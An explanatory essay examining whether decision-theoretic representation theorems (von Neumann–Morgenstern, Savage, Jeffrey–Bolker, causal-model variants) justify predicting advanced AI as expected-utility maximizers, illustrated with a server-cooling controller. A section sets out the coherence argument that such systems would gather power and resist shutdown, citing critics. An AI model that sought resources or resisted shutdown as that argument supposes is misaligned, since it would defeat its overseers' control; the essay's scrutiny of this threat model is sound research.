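# Do representation theorems license modeling advanced AI as utility maximizers over causal world models?

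## The question and what a representation theorem is

In decision theory, a representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, called axioms, then numbers can describe those preferences. The numbers are usually utilities, which measure how good each possible result is for the agent, and probabilities, which measure how likely the agent thinks each result is. An agent that satisfies the axioms ranks its options as if it had multiplied each result's utility by its probability, added up the products to get each option's expected utility, and preferred the options with higher totals. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1944.

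According to Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* (published in 2011 as *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*), philosophers have wanted representation theorems to give a precise account of degrees of belief and utilities, and to justify the rule that people ought to maximize expected utility. Writers on AI safety instead use the theorems to try to predict how very capable AI systems will behave, ideally before anyone builds them. If such systems had to obey the axioms, one could treat any of them as the maximizer of some utility function, whatever its architecture or its developers' intentions. One could also attribute to it a causal world model, an account of which things in the world bring about which others, since an agent can hardly rank its actions without some view of their effects. The question is how much of this reasoning the theorems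 support.

### Preferences and utilities

Every theorem of this kind starts from an agent's preference relation ≽ over some set of options, where A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

Many economists hold that an agent's preference, written A ≽ B, is only a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgment that one option is better, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. The economists' reading is easier to apply to software, because anyone can record what a program chooses, while it is much less clear what would count as a program's judgment.

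If the set of options is finite and the ranking has no gaps or cycles, it is easy to assign the options numbers so that better ones get higher numbers. But those numbers record only the order. To learn how much better one option is than another, von Neumann and Morgenstern looked at choices between gambles.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Suppose a program controls a data centre's cooling, and only the temperature of the server hall matters to it. The hall can stay normal, run warm or overheat. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, so (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) means a 50% chance that the hall stays normal, a 30% chance that it runs warm and a 20% chance that it overheats. A mixture of two lotteries L and N, written αL + (1−α)N, gives the agent L with probability α and N otherwise. The theorem treats a mixture as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.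 The theorem has four axioms.

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αL + (1−α)N ≻ M and M ≻ βL + (1−β)N.
- Independence: for any L, M and N and any α above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1−α)N ≽ αM + (1−α)N.

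Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that an agent would reject a gamble over even the slightest chance of it. People often reject this when the bad outcome is death and the gain is ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence means that a component common to two gambles should not affect which one the agent prefers. It is the most contested of the four axioms because the economist Maurice Allais described choices in 1953 in which many people violate it without seeming irrational.

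Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is that a preference relation over the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving one number to each outcome x, such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability of x under L, so each side is an expected utility. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form au + b with a > 0. Such a function is a positive affine transformation of u, which changes only the zero point and the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

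With three outcomes one can follow the construction by hand. Suppose the controller prefers a normal hall to a warm one and a warm one to an overheated one. Its operators offer it a warm hall for certain, or else a gamble with probability p of a normal hall and probability 1−p of an overheated one. When p is close to 1 it takes the gamble, and when p is close to 0 it takes the warm hall. The axioms guarantee exactly one value of p at which it is indifferent. Say that value is 3/4. Then set u(normal) = 1, u(overheated) = 0 and u(warm) = 3/4. (The Stanford entry gets the same three numbers from a choice among holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.)

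Compare L = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with M = (0.2, 0.8, 0). By independence, the controller is indifferent to replacing "warm" in each lottery with the gamble that it finds equally good. L then gives a normal hall with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.725 and an overheated one otherwise. M gives a normal hall with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 and an overheated one otherwise. Since the two gambles now have the same possible outcomes, the controller prefers M, which has the better chance of the good one. The probabilities 0.725 and 0.8 are the expected utilities of L and M. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out this argument for any finite number of outcomes in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

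So three numbers settle the controller's choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over the three temperatures. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short explainer, picks out this compression as the interesting part of the theorem. In fact only the 3/4 carries information, since the 1 and the 0 were free choices. Other scales do just as well if they keep "warm" three quarters of the way up:

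| Scale | Normal | Warm | Overheated | Value of L | Value of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.8 |
| 4u + 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| u² | 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.669 | 0.65 |

Squaring the utilities preserves the order of the three temperatures but reverses the order of L and M, so u² describes an agent with different preferences. Because the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, the theorem gives no meaning to comparisons of how strongly two controllers prefer a cool hall.

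Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. This brings the theory closer to the situation of a real agent, which isn't told the probabilities, but it still leaves open what the agent believes about causes.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that the model explains. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing the variables into exogenous ones, whose values are set by factors outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values are set by the equations. A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. Because no variable may depend on itself through a chain of others, the context and the equations together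 determine the value of every endogenous variable.

The data centre needs four variables. The weather W is exogenous and may be cold (0), mild (1) or hot (2). The fan F is off (0) or on (1), the temperature T of the hall is normal (0), warm (1) or overheated (2), and the alarm A is silent (0) or ringing (1). The equations are:

- F = min(W, 1). Left to itself, the fan runs whenever the weather is not cold.
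- T = max(W − F, 0). Warmer weather heats the hall, and the fan takes off one step.
- A = min(T, 1). The alarm rings whenever the hall is above normal.

The first equation describes the built-in wiring. The controller is a learned program that can leave this wiring alone or override it.

Overriding a variable is called intervening on it. The intervention do[X←x] replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of both, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame. In the data centre, do[F←0] keeps the fan off whatever the weather, and do[A←0] silences the alarm.

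| Weather | No intervention | do[F←0] | do[A←0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | F=0, T=0, A=0 | F=0, T=0, A=0 | F=0, T=0, A=0 |
| Mild | F=1, T=0, A=0 | F=0, T=1, A=1 | F=1, T=0, A=0 |
| Hot | F=1, T=1, A=1 | F=0, T=2, A=1 | F=1, T=1, A=0 |

If the logs show that the fan is off and nobody has touched it, an engineer can conclude that the weather is cold and the hall's temperature is normal. But if the engineer switches the fan off, that reveals nothing about the weather, and on a mild or hot day the hall will heat up. Similarly, a silent alarm is good evidence that the hall's temperature is normal as long as nobody has tampered with it, but silencing the alarm doesn't cool the hall. The equations distinguish observing a device's state from setting it, which a table of correlations from normal operation would not.

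Causal models connect with utilities once the agent has probabilities for the weather. Suppose the controller gives cold, mild and hot weather probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then do[F←0] produces a normal, warm or overheated hall with those same probabilities, which is the lottery L from before, with an expected utility of 0.725. Leaving the wiring alone gives a normal hall with probability 0.8 and a warm one with probability 0.2, for an expected utility of 0.95, so the controller prefers not to intervene. A controller with the same utilities that believed the fan had no effect, and so used T = W as its temperature equation, would be indifferent between the two actions. Preferences over interventions are therefore evidence about the equations an agent seems to rely on. An agent can also be unsure of the equations, which Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*,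 model as a probability distribution over whole causal models.

### What "license" may mean

Suppose a controller's preferences satisfy the axioms. Someone who concludes that the controller is a utility maximizer may mean one of three quite different things.

The weakest is an as-if description, on which the controller's preferences are those that a maximizer of some utility function would have. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem by itself establishes only this. A controller that looked up every answer in a stored table, with no utilities or probabilities in its code, would fit the description as well as one that calculated expected utilities, provided that its answers obeyed the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg compare the case to a bank machine, which one can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

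A more useful claim is a prediction of behaviour in new situations. An engineer who has watched the controller through a mild spring wants to know what it will do in a heatwave, or after a contractor has rewired the fan. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, thinks that Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, increasingly works for AI agents. Levine also shows that it can fail. A thermostat looks as though it wants the room at a certain temperature, but if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to every drop in temperature by cooling the room further. The theorems are of limited help in predicting new behaviour because they start from the whole preference relation, including preferences between options that nobody has ever offered the agent. An observer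 has only a finite record of choices and must assume that the rest will fit the pattern.

The most demanding claim attributes beliefs and goals to the system itself, as internal states that produce its choices. Meacham and Weisberg illustrate how this differs from an as-if description with a story about Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximizer who takes on all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these no longer match his actual beliefs and desires. A researcher who hopes to find an AI system's goal in its network, and perhaps change it, relies on this stronger claim, since an as-if description doesn't guarantee that the network contains such a goal.

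### The argument in four premises

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins by asking why expected utility should come into the discussion of AI at all, since an AI has no reason to care which formalism is popular among academics. The usual answer is a coherence argument, which says that agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory give something up and get nothing in return. Thornley (2023), who criticizes such arguments in *There are no coherence theorems*, notes that their proponents typically go on to infer that advanced systems will gather power and resources and resist shutdown. The full argument, including the causal world model, has four premises.

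1. Capable agents obey the axioms. The reason on offer, which Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out in order to criticize it, is that other parties can exploit an agent that breaks them, for instance with a money pump (a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own lights), and advanced AI should be able to avoid exploitation.

2. The axioms yield an expected-utility representation. This is what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved for lotteries with known probabilities, and Savage for options whose probabilities the agent must supply.

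3. The beliefs in that representation amount to a causal world model. An agent that ranks interventions needs a view of their effects, and Halpern and Piermont proved that preferences over interventions, if they satisfy suitable axioms, have a representation consisting of a causal model, a probability distribution over contexts and a utility function.

4. A representable agent has goals of the kind that matter for AI risk. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, a thesis known as instrumental convergence, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes but identifies as a driver of concern about existential risk from AI.

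## Savage's theorem and the acts it requires

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) starts from only an agent's ranking of its options, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern also need the probabilities in advance. But Savage's agent has to rank a huge number of options, most of which it could never carry out.

### States, consequences and acts

Savage's theory is built from states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and Savage meant this broadly, to include money, health and the will of God. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is the act that assigns a six-egg omelet to the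 state in which the egg is good and no omelet to the state in which it is rotten.

For the cooling controller, the states are cold, mild and hot weather. Suppose the controller can also shut down the servers, which adds a fourth consequence, "offline", to the three temperatures. Suppose also that it ranks being offline below an overheated hall. The equations of its causal model then give the following results.

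| Action | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wiring alone | normal | normal | warm |
| Silence the alarm | normal | normal | warm |
| Force the fan on | normal | normal | warm |
| Keep the fan off | normal | warm | overheated |
| Shut the servers down | offline | offline | offline |

Savage identifies an act with its row of consequences, so leaving the wiring alone, silencing the alarm and forcing the fan on are a single act for this controller, whose preferences concern only the hall. He also counts a whole plan, such as "shut down if it is hot, otherwise do nothing", as one act, which the agent chooses once, in advance.

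### The seven postulates

Savage's axioms, which he calls postulates, concern the ranking ≽ of acts. He compares two consequences x and y by comparing the constant acts that yield them in every state. A set of states, such as "mild or hot", is an event. An agent ranks f ≽ g given an event E if it ranks f at least as high as g once the two acts are changed outside E so that they agree there. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, in effect treating it as impossible. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, restate the postulates roughly as follows.

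- P1 (ordering): ≽ is complete and transitive.
- P2 (the sure-thing principle): if two acts agree outside E, it makes no difference what they agree on there. Suppose that f and g agree outside E, that f′ and g′ also agree outside E, and that inside E f′ matches f and g′ matches g. Then f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′.
- P3 (state independence): if E is not null, then x ≽ y given E if and only if x ≽ y. News about the weather never changes which temperature the controller prefers.
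- P4 (bets): the agent's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then an agent that would rather have "x if D, otherwise y" than "x if E, otherwise y" would also rather have "x′ if D, otherwise y′" than "x′ if E, otherwise y′".
- P5 (non-triviality): x ≻ y for at least one pair of consequences.
- P6 (fine partitions): if f ≻ g, then for any consequence x one can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting x in place of f's consequences throughout any one of them, or in place of g's, leaves the preference as it was.
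- P7 (dominance): if f is at least as good, given E, as every consequence that g yields in E, then f ≽ g given E. The same holds with "at most as good".

Savage motivates P2 with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now.

Savage compared the postulates to the rules of logic. He wanted them mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, and he thought they were crude and shallow as a theory of how people behave. Coherence arguments about AI are meant to predict what a system will do, so they need the postulates to describe how the system behaves.

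### From bets to probabilities to utilities

The proof begins with a choice between two bets. Suppose one bet gives the controller a normal hall if D occurs and an overheated one otherwise, and the other offers the same prizes depending on E. If the controller prefers to bet on D, it treats D as more probable than E, and by P4 it would have the same preference for any other pair of prizes. Savage's own example is a man holding a brown egg and a white egg, who will get a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. The experimenters promise to replace both eggs with good ones either way, so the dollar is his only stake in the choice.

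P1 to P5 guarantee that these comparisons are complete and transitive, and that the order of D and E stays the same when a third event that overlaps neither is added to both. People's actual bets can break this last rule. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, discusses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". On Savage's reading, the first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies that it is less probable.

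Even an agent whose bets obey the rule might not have numerical probabilities. Gaifman and Liu mention a counterexample from 1959 with five states, in which no assignment of probabilities agrees with the comparisons. P6 rules such cases out. Applied to bets, it implies that if D is more probable than E, one can divide the set of states into pieces so small that adding any one of them to E still leaves E less probable than D. Savage proves that the set of states can then be divided into n almost equally probable pieces, for arbitrarily large n. Let k(n) be the largest number of these pieces whose union is no more probable than D. The probability of D is the limit of k(n)/n as n grows.

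For example, ten flips of a fair coin have 1,024 equally probable sequences. Suppose that the controller would rather bet on mild weather than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on mild weather. Its probability for mild weather then lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008, and more flips would narrow the range.

Once the events have probabilities, any act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery. Savage shows that his first six postulates imply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for these lotteries, so that the utilities follow as before. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. When there are finitely many, the conclusion is that

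f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)),

where the sums run over states (or, strictly, over events on which both acts are constant). There is only one such probability function P, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The controller with three kinds of weather can't satisfy P6. Suppose hot weather is the least probable state that the controller doesn't treat as impossible. P6 implies that one can divide the states into events each less probable than hot weather. But one of those events must contain hot weather, and that event can't be less probable than hot weather. The same argument applies to any finite set of states. Adding coin flips avoids the problem by splitting "hot" into "hot and heads" and "hot and tails", then splitting each of these again without end. So Savage's agent needs attitudes to infinitely many states.

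Later work reduces this demand somewhat. Savage's proof needs at least as many events as there are real numbers, whereas Gaifman and Liu's proof works with a countable set of events. Hens (1992), in *A Note on Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States*, allows finitely many states by replacing P6 with a continuity assumption about the consequences. He also assumes smooth preferences, which is more natural when the consequences are sums of money than when they are four conditions of a server hall.

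### Every function is an act

In the proof, a bet on mild weather gives the controller an overheated hall if the weather is cold, even though in cold weather the hall stays normal whether the fan is on or off. Savage could use such bets because he assumed that every function from states to consequences is an act. This assumption isn't among his seven postulates, but Bradley thinks it important enough to add as P0, under the name "rectangular field", which he takes from the philosopher John Broome.

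With three states and four consequences, there are 4³ = 64 functions from states to consequences. The controller's five actions supply only three of them. If it can check the weather before it acts, it can also use plans that choose an action for each kind of weather. In cold weather it can have a normal hall or be offline. In mild weather it can have a normal hall, a warm hall or be offline, and in hot weather a warm hall, an overheated hall or be offline. Its plans therefore supply 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 functions. Each of the other 46 includes a consequence that the equations rule out in that weather, such as a normal hall in hot weather. Adding ten coin flips to satisfy P6 slightly better gives 3,072 states, and the number of functions from those states to the four consequences has 1,850 digits.

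The theory relies especially on constant acts, since they define the ranking of consequences, and the controller can perform only one of the four, which is to be offline in any weather. Keeping the hall normal in any weather would require a stronger fan, and making it overheat in any weather would require a heater. Gaifman and Liu find the same problem in Savage's omelet example, where the constant act for a six-egg omelet has to make a good omelet even from five good eggs and a rotten one. The cook may be able to imagine this, but he also has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside something as ordinary as washing a saucer.

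The theorem has to derive the controller's probabilities from its preferences over acts it can't perform, because its preferences among the acts it can perform fit almost any beliefs about the weather. Suppose that the controller can't check the weather, and that it prefers leaving the wiring alone to keeping the fan off, and keeping the fan off to shutting down. Its utilities for the three temperatures are still 1, 0.75 and 0, and its utility for being offline is −1. Any probabilities for the weather then produce this ranking, unless the controller is certain of cold.

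### The acts of a learned policy

It is hard to say even what the real acts of a trained AI system are. The system follows a policy, a learned rule that maps its observations so far to its next output. A robot outputs motor commands, while a language model outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of those tokens form tool calls, such as an instruction to another program to switch off a fan.

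A token isn't an act in Savage's sense, because it doesn't determine a particular function from weather to temperature. The token "0" might complete a command to the fan or a sentence about football. A motor command that moves a robot's arm by a millimetre doesn't determine such a function either. A tool call comes closer, but its effect on the hall still depends on the calls that follow it.

A whole policy fits Savage's notion of an act better, since he treats a plan as a single choice. But a trained network with fixed weights has only one policy, and watching it follow that policy doesn't show how it would rank the others, or whether it ranks them. To get a set of choices the postulates could apply to, a researcher has to work at some level in between, for example by treating each day's setting of the fan as one choice from a short menu. That menu is the researcher's description of what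 the system is doing, and another researcher might reasonably draw up a different one.

Bradley raises this difficulty for people as well. An observer can see which option someone picks, but not which consequences the person expects from it in each state. Choices reveal preferences only if the observer and the agent describe the options in the same way. A controller that keeps its fan off in July might assign higher utility to heat, or it might use an equation in which the fan has no effect. An observer can usually resolve this ambiguity with people by asking them, but Bradley points out that the observer might as well ask what they prefer, which defeats the purpose of relying on behaviour alone.

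Measuring preferences over the missing acts is harder still. Savage describes a device he learned from the statistician W. Allen Wallis. A man on a hot day ranks a swim, a shower and a glass of beer, knowing that the experimenter will draw two of the three at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. One decision then reveals his whole ranking. The device works only for things the experimenter can deliver, and nobody can deliver a normal hall in hot weather with this fan. An engineer could feed the controller false temperature readings in a simulator, but that would show how it responds to unfamiliar inputs, not how it ranks an impossible act in its usual surroundings.

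A language model will at least answer questions about impossible acts, such as one that keeps a hall normal in any weather. Savage thought that asking people what they would do was a reasonable compromise between economy and rigour for studying their behaviour. The model's answers might even satisfy all seven postulates, but we would still need to show that they are related to the tool calls the same model makes when it is running a data centre.

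### Hypothetical choices and two constant acts

Defenders of Savage can reply that the extra acts are only idealized, hypothetical choices. Bradley reports that the economist Robert Aumann, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987), objected to acts that make no sense. Savage answered that they serve "something like construction lines in geometry". Construction lines are added to a figure to help prove something about it. Savage also answered that one can say whether an act would be attractive even if it isn't available.

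This seems a fair defence for a person using the theory to think. Someone who has never considered a particular bet can consider it now, form a preference and check it against their others. The defence is weaker when the aim is to predict a machine, because the controller's real choices don't determine how it ranks the missing acts in the way a triangle determines where its construction lines meet. Some of those acts may also be incoherent. Bradley's example is life insurance, where one consequence is "the policy pays out and I am dead". The theory needs an act that yields this consequence in states where the person is alive. Some writers say that a framework lacks austerity if it requires an agent to have such rankings, and that it also lacks richness if, like Savage's, it has no probabilities for the agent's own acts.

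Gaifman and Liu partly solve this problem by proving a version of the theorem that needs only two constant acts, provided that the agent isn't indifferent between them. Their version covers only acts with finitely many consequences, which they argue is all that a theory of realistic decisions needs.

The controller falls short even of this, because it has only one constant act. But suppose that its operators also let it move all the computing to a distant site, and that it prefers this to being offline whatever the local weather. It can now make real bets, such as "move the work if it is mild, otherwise shut down". Set the utility of being offline at 0 and that of moving the work at 1. To find the utility of a warm hall, start from mild weather, in which the controller can produce one. Compare these two plans:

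- Keep the fan off if it is mild, and shut down otherwise.
- Move the work if it is mild and a fair coin lands heads, and shut down otherwise.

If the controller is indifferent between them, a warm hall has utility 1/2, the probability of "mild and heads" divided by the probability of "mild". Deriving this utility does not require imagining a warm hall in cold weather.

This is an improvement, and it may be enough for some purposes if the software can read a thermometer and a random number generator. Gaifman and Liu still need Savage's first six postulates, which together require infinitely many events. Like Savage, they also let the agent combine any two acts into one that follows the first if an event occurs and the second if it doesn't. The controller can combine its plans this way based on today's weather, but not directly based on whether next summer will be hot. A warm hall's utility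 of 1/2, which came from mild weather alone, also has to hold in every other state.

### Separating probability from utility

Without that last requirement, the theorem can't separate what an agent believes from what it values. Suppose the weather can only be mild or hot. One controller gives each a probability of 1/2 and has the usual utilities u. Another gives mild weather a probability of 3/4 and hot weather 1/4, but its utilities are (2/3)u in mild weather and 2u in hot weather, perhaps because customers need the servers more in a heatwave.

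| Act | Mild | Hot | p = (1/2, 1/2), utility u | p = (3/4, 1/4), utilities (2/3)u and 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wiring alone | normal | warm | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.75 = 0.875 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.875 |
| Keep the fan off | warm | overheated | 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.375 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 2 × 0 = 0.375 |

The totals agree for every act, including the impossible ones, because 3/4 × 2/3 and 1/4 × 2 both equal 1/2. The same method works for any other probabilities p′ that are positive wherever p is, if we multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/p′(s). Bradley uses it to show that, if there are finitely many states, we can describe any of Savage's agents as thinking them all equally probable.

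P3 doesn't exclude the second description, since (2/3)u and 2u put the consequences in the same order. Savage's probabilities are unique only among descriptions in which utility doesn't vary with the state, and Bradley argues that the postulates don't require such a description.

If both controllers receive the same evidence about the weather and update in the standard way, their choices will go on matching, because the evidence multiplies both sets of probabilities by the same factors. Their choices will stop matching if an engineer directly sets each controller's probability of hot weather to 1/10. The controller with constant utilities then gives hot weather one ninth as much weight as mild weather, while the other gives it one third as much. A researcher who wants to correct a system's beliefs without changing its values therefore needs to know which kind of controller it is, but can't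 learn this from the choices it made before the change.

Putting the weather into the consequences, so that "warm hall on a hot day" and "warm hall on a mild day" count as different results, would address this problem but create another. Every function from states to consequences has to be an act, so some act must produce a warm hall on a hot day when the day is mild. Bradley concludes that the two assumptions are in tension, because state independence requires detailed descriptions of consequences, and the more detailed they are, the fewer states they can occur in. Savage suggested to Aumann that a consequence is ultimately an experience, whose value wouldn't depend on the state. Bradley isn't persuaded, because he would normally rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend had just died.

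### The causal assumptions

In Savage's theory, the agent's choice must not affect which state obtains. An analyst would violate this requirement by taking the temperature of the hall as the state, with electricity costs as part of the consequence.

| Act | Hall is normal | Hall is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Fan on | normal, higher bill | warm, higher bill |
| Fan off | normal, lower bill | warm, lower bill |

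The fan-off row has the better consequence in both columns, so by Savage's postulates the controller should prefer to keep the fan off. This is bad advice in mild weather, when the fan determines which column the controller ends up in. In Bradley's example, someone deciding whether to insure a house might take "fire" and "no fire" as the states, but people with insurance may be less careful, and a few commit arson.

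Weather is a suitable state for the controller because the fan has no effect on it. The analyst needed the causal model to know this, and also used its equations to fill in the row for each action. Savage's theorem then takes these rows as given and returns probabilities for the weather and utilities for the temperatures. The equations can't be a discovery about the agent, since the analyst had already used them to describe the acts.

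Savage's framework can represent uncertainty about causes by splitting states. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, each state becomes two, one in which it will and one in which it won't. Likewise, a controller that isn't sure whether its fan works faces six states instead of three (and 4,096 functions from states to outcomes instead of 64), and its probability for "the fan works" is a belief about causation. But someone still has to list the causal possibilities beforehand. Schipper's *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* quotes Kenneth Arrow's definition of a state as a description so complete that anyone who knew it to be true would know what every action would lead to. A list of such states therefore already specifies what each intervention would do in each state.

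So Savage's theorem on its own doesn't support the premise that a coherent agent's beliefs amount to a causal world model. Supporting it would require deriving the model's equations from preferences over interventions, as Halpern and Piermont do.

### Small worlds

Savage didn't think anyone could apply his theory to everything at once. Since a plan counts as one act, an agent that followed the theory strictly would choose a single plan for the rest of its life, covering every contingency in advance. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and added that people couldn't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. They can instead apply the theory to a small world, a simplified problem with a manageable list of states and consequences. He admitted he couldn't give criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience.

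The consequences in a small world are never quite final. Savage imagines Jones choosing between a sedan and a convertible. How much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he takes a holiday somewhere warm, and he may regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill. Savage therefore treats each consequence in the small world as an act in a larger "grand world", with its own uncertain results.

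He then found that a small world could satisfy all seven postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. Let P be the agent's probabilities in the grand world. Take two consequences in the small world, a better and a worse one, and let d(E) be the average difference in value between them when E occurs and d the average difference overall. The probability of E that one would infer from the agent's choices in the small world is

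Q(E) = P(E) × d(E)/d.

Suppose the controller's grand-world probability of hot weather is 1/4, and having a normal hall instead of an overheated one is worth 2 in hot weather and 2/3 in mild weather, so the average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2 = 1. Then Q(hot) = 1/4 × 2 = 1/2. (Adding coin flips to the states to satisfy P6 doesn't change this figure.) These are the numbers of the two controllers above. An observer who treats "normal" and "overheated" as final consequences will here attribute to the controller twice its actual probability of hot weather. Savage thought such mistakes would be rare in practice, but he could find no workable test for them and considered that a reason for caution.

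Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that later Bayesians have ignored Savage's restriction of his theory to small worlds and treat it as the rational way to make any decision. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, questions what the theory achieves even within a small world. He argues that people construct their small worlds, and to a large extent their probabilities and preferences, while analysing a problem. On his account, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy to a gambler's problem in a pure game of chance. He thinks the analogy is sometimes convincing, but that another kind of argument can be better.

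The analogy is quite good for the cooling controller, since the weather has known frequencies and only a few conditions in the hall matter. It is much less clear for the systems in arguments about AI risk, which are supposed to act for years in an open-ended world and gather resources in ways their developers didn't foresee. Nobody has a list of states for that problem. A researcher can still write one and model the system as maximizing expected utility over it, as in Savage's theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained network divides the world into the same states.

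## The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem and what it leaves out about causes

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory of expected utility in which an agent ranks propositions, with no separate states, consequences and acts. Each proposition gets both a probability and a utility. "The weather is hot", "the hall is warm" and "I will keep the fan off" are all propositions, so the controller can have beliefs and preferences about its own acts as well as the weather. Unlike Savage's agent, Jeffrey and Bolker's agent doesn't have to rank every function from states to consequences.

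### Desirability

Jeffrey's name for the utility of a proposition is desirability. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, explain it as how pleased the agent would be to learn that the proposition is true. Write P(A) for the probability of A and U(A) for its desirability. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

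Suppose the controller leaves the wiring alone. Mild weather then means a normal hall, with desirability 1, and hot weather means a warm hall, with desirability 0.75. Mild and hot weather have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, so the desirability of "mild or hot" is (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75)/0.5 = 0.9.

In Jeffrey's theory, no proposition is a final consequence with a utility that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends, which Savage had given as an example of a consequence. How good the swim is depends on the chance of cramp, and how bad a cramp is depends on the chance of drowning.

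### The axioms and the theorem

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, so if it contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". The agent ranks all of them except the impossible proposition. The theorem has four axioms.

- Ordering: ≽ is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: roughly, if a sequence of propositions closes in on A, the agent's preferences about them close in on its preferences about A.
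- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B.
- Impartiality: suppose that A, B and C are pairwise incompatible, that A ~ B but not A ~ C, and that (A or C) ~ (B or C). Then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D incompatible with A and B.

The controller's figures satisfy averaging, since "mild or hot" at 0.9 lies between "mild" at 1 and "hot" at 0.75. Broome points out that this axiom is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which covers mixtures with any probabilities. Averaging applies to disjunctions, in which each proposition keeps the probability it already has. Nobody has to imagine a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather, which Jeffrey considered the main advantage of his theory.

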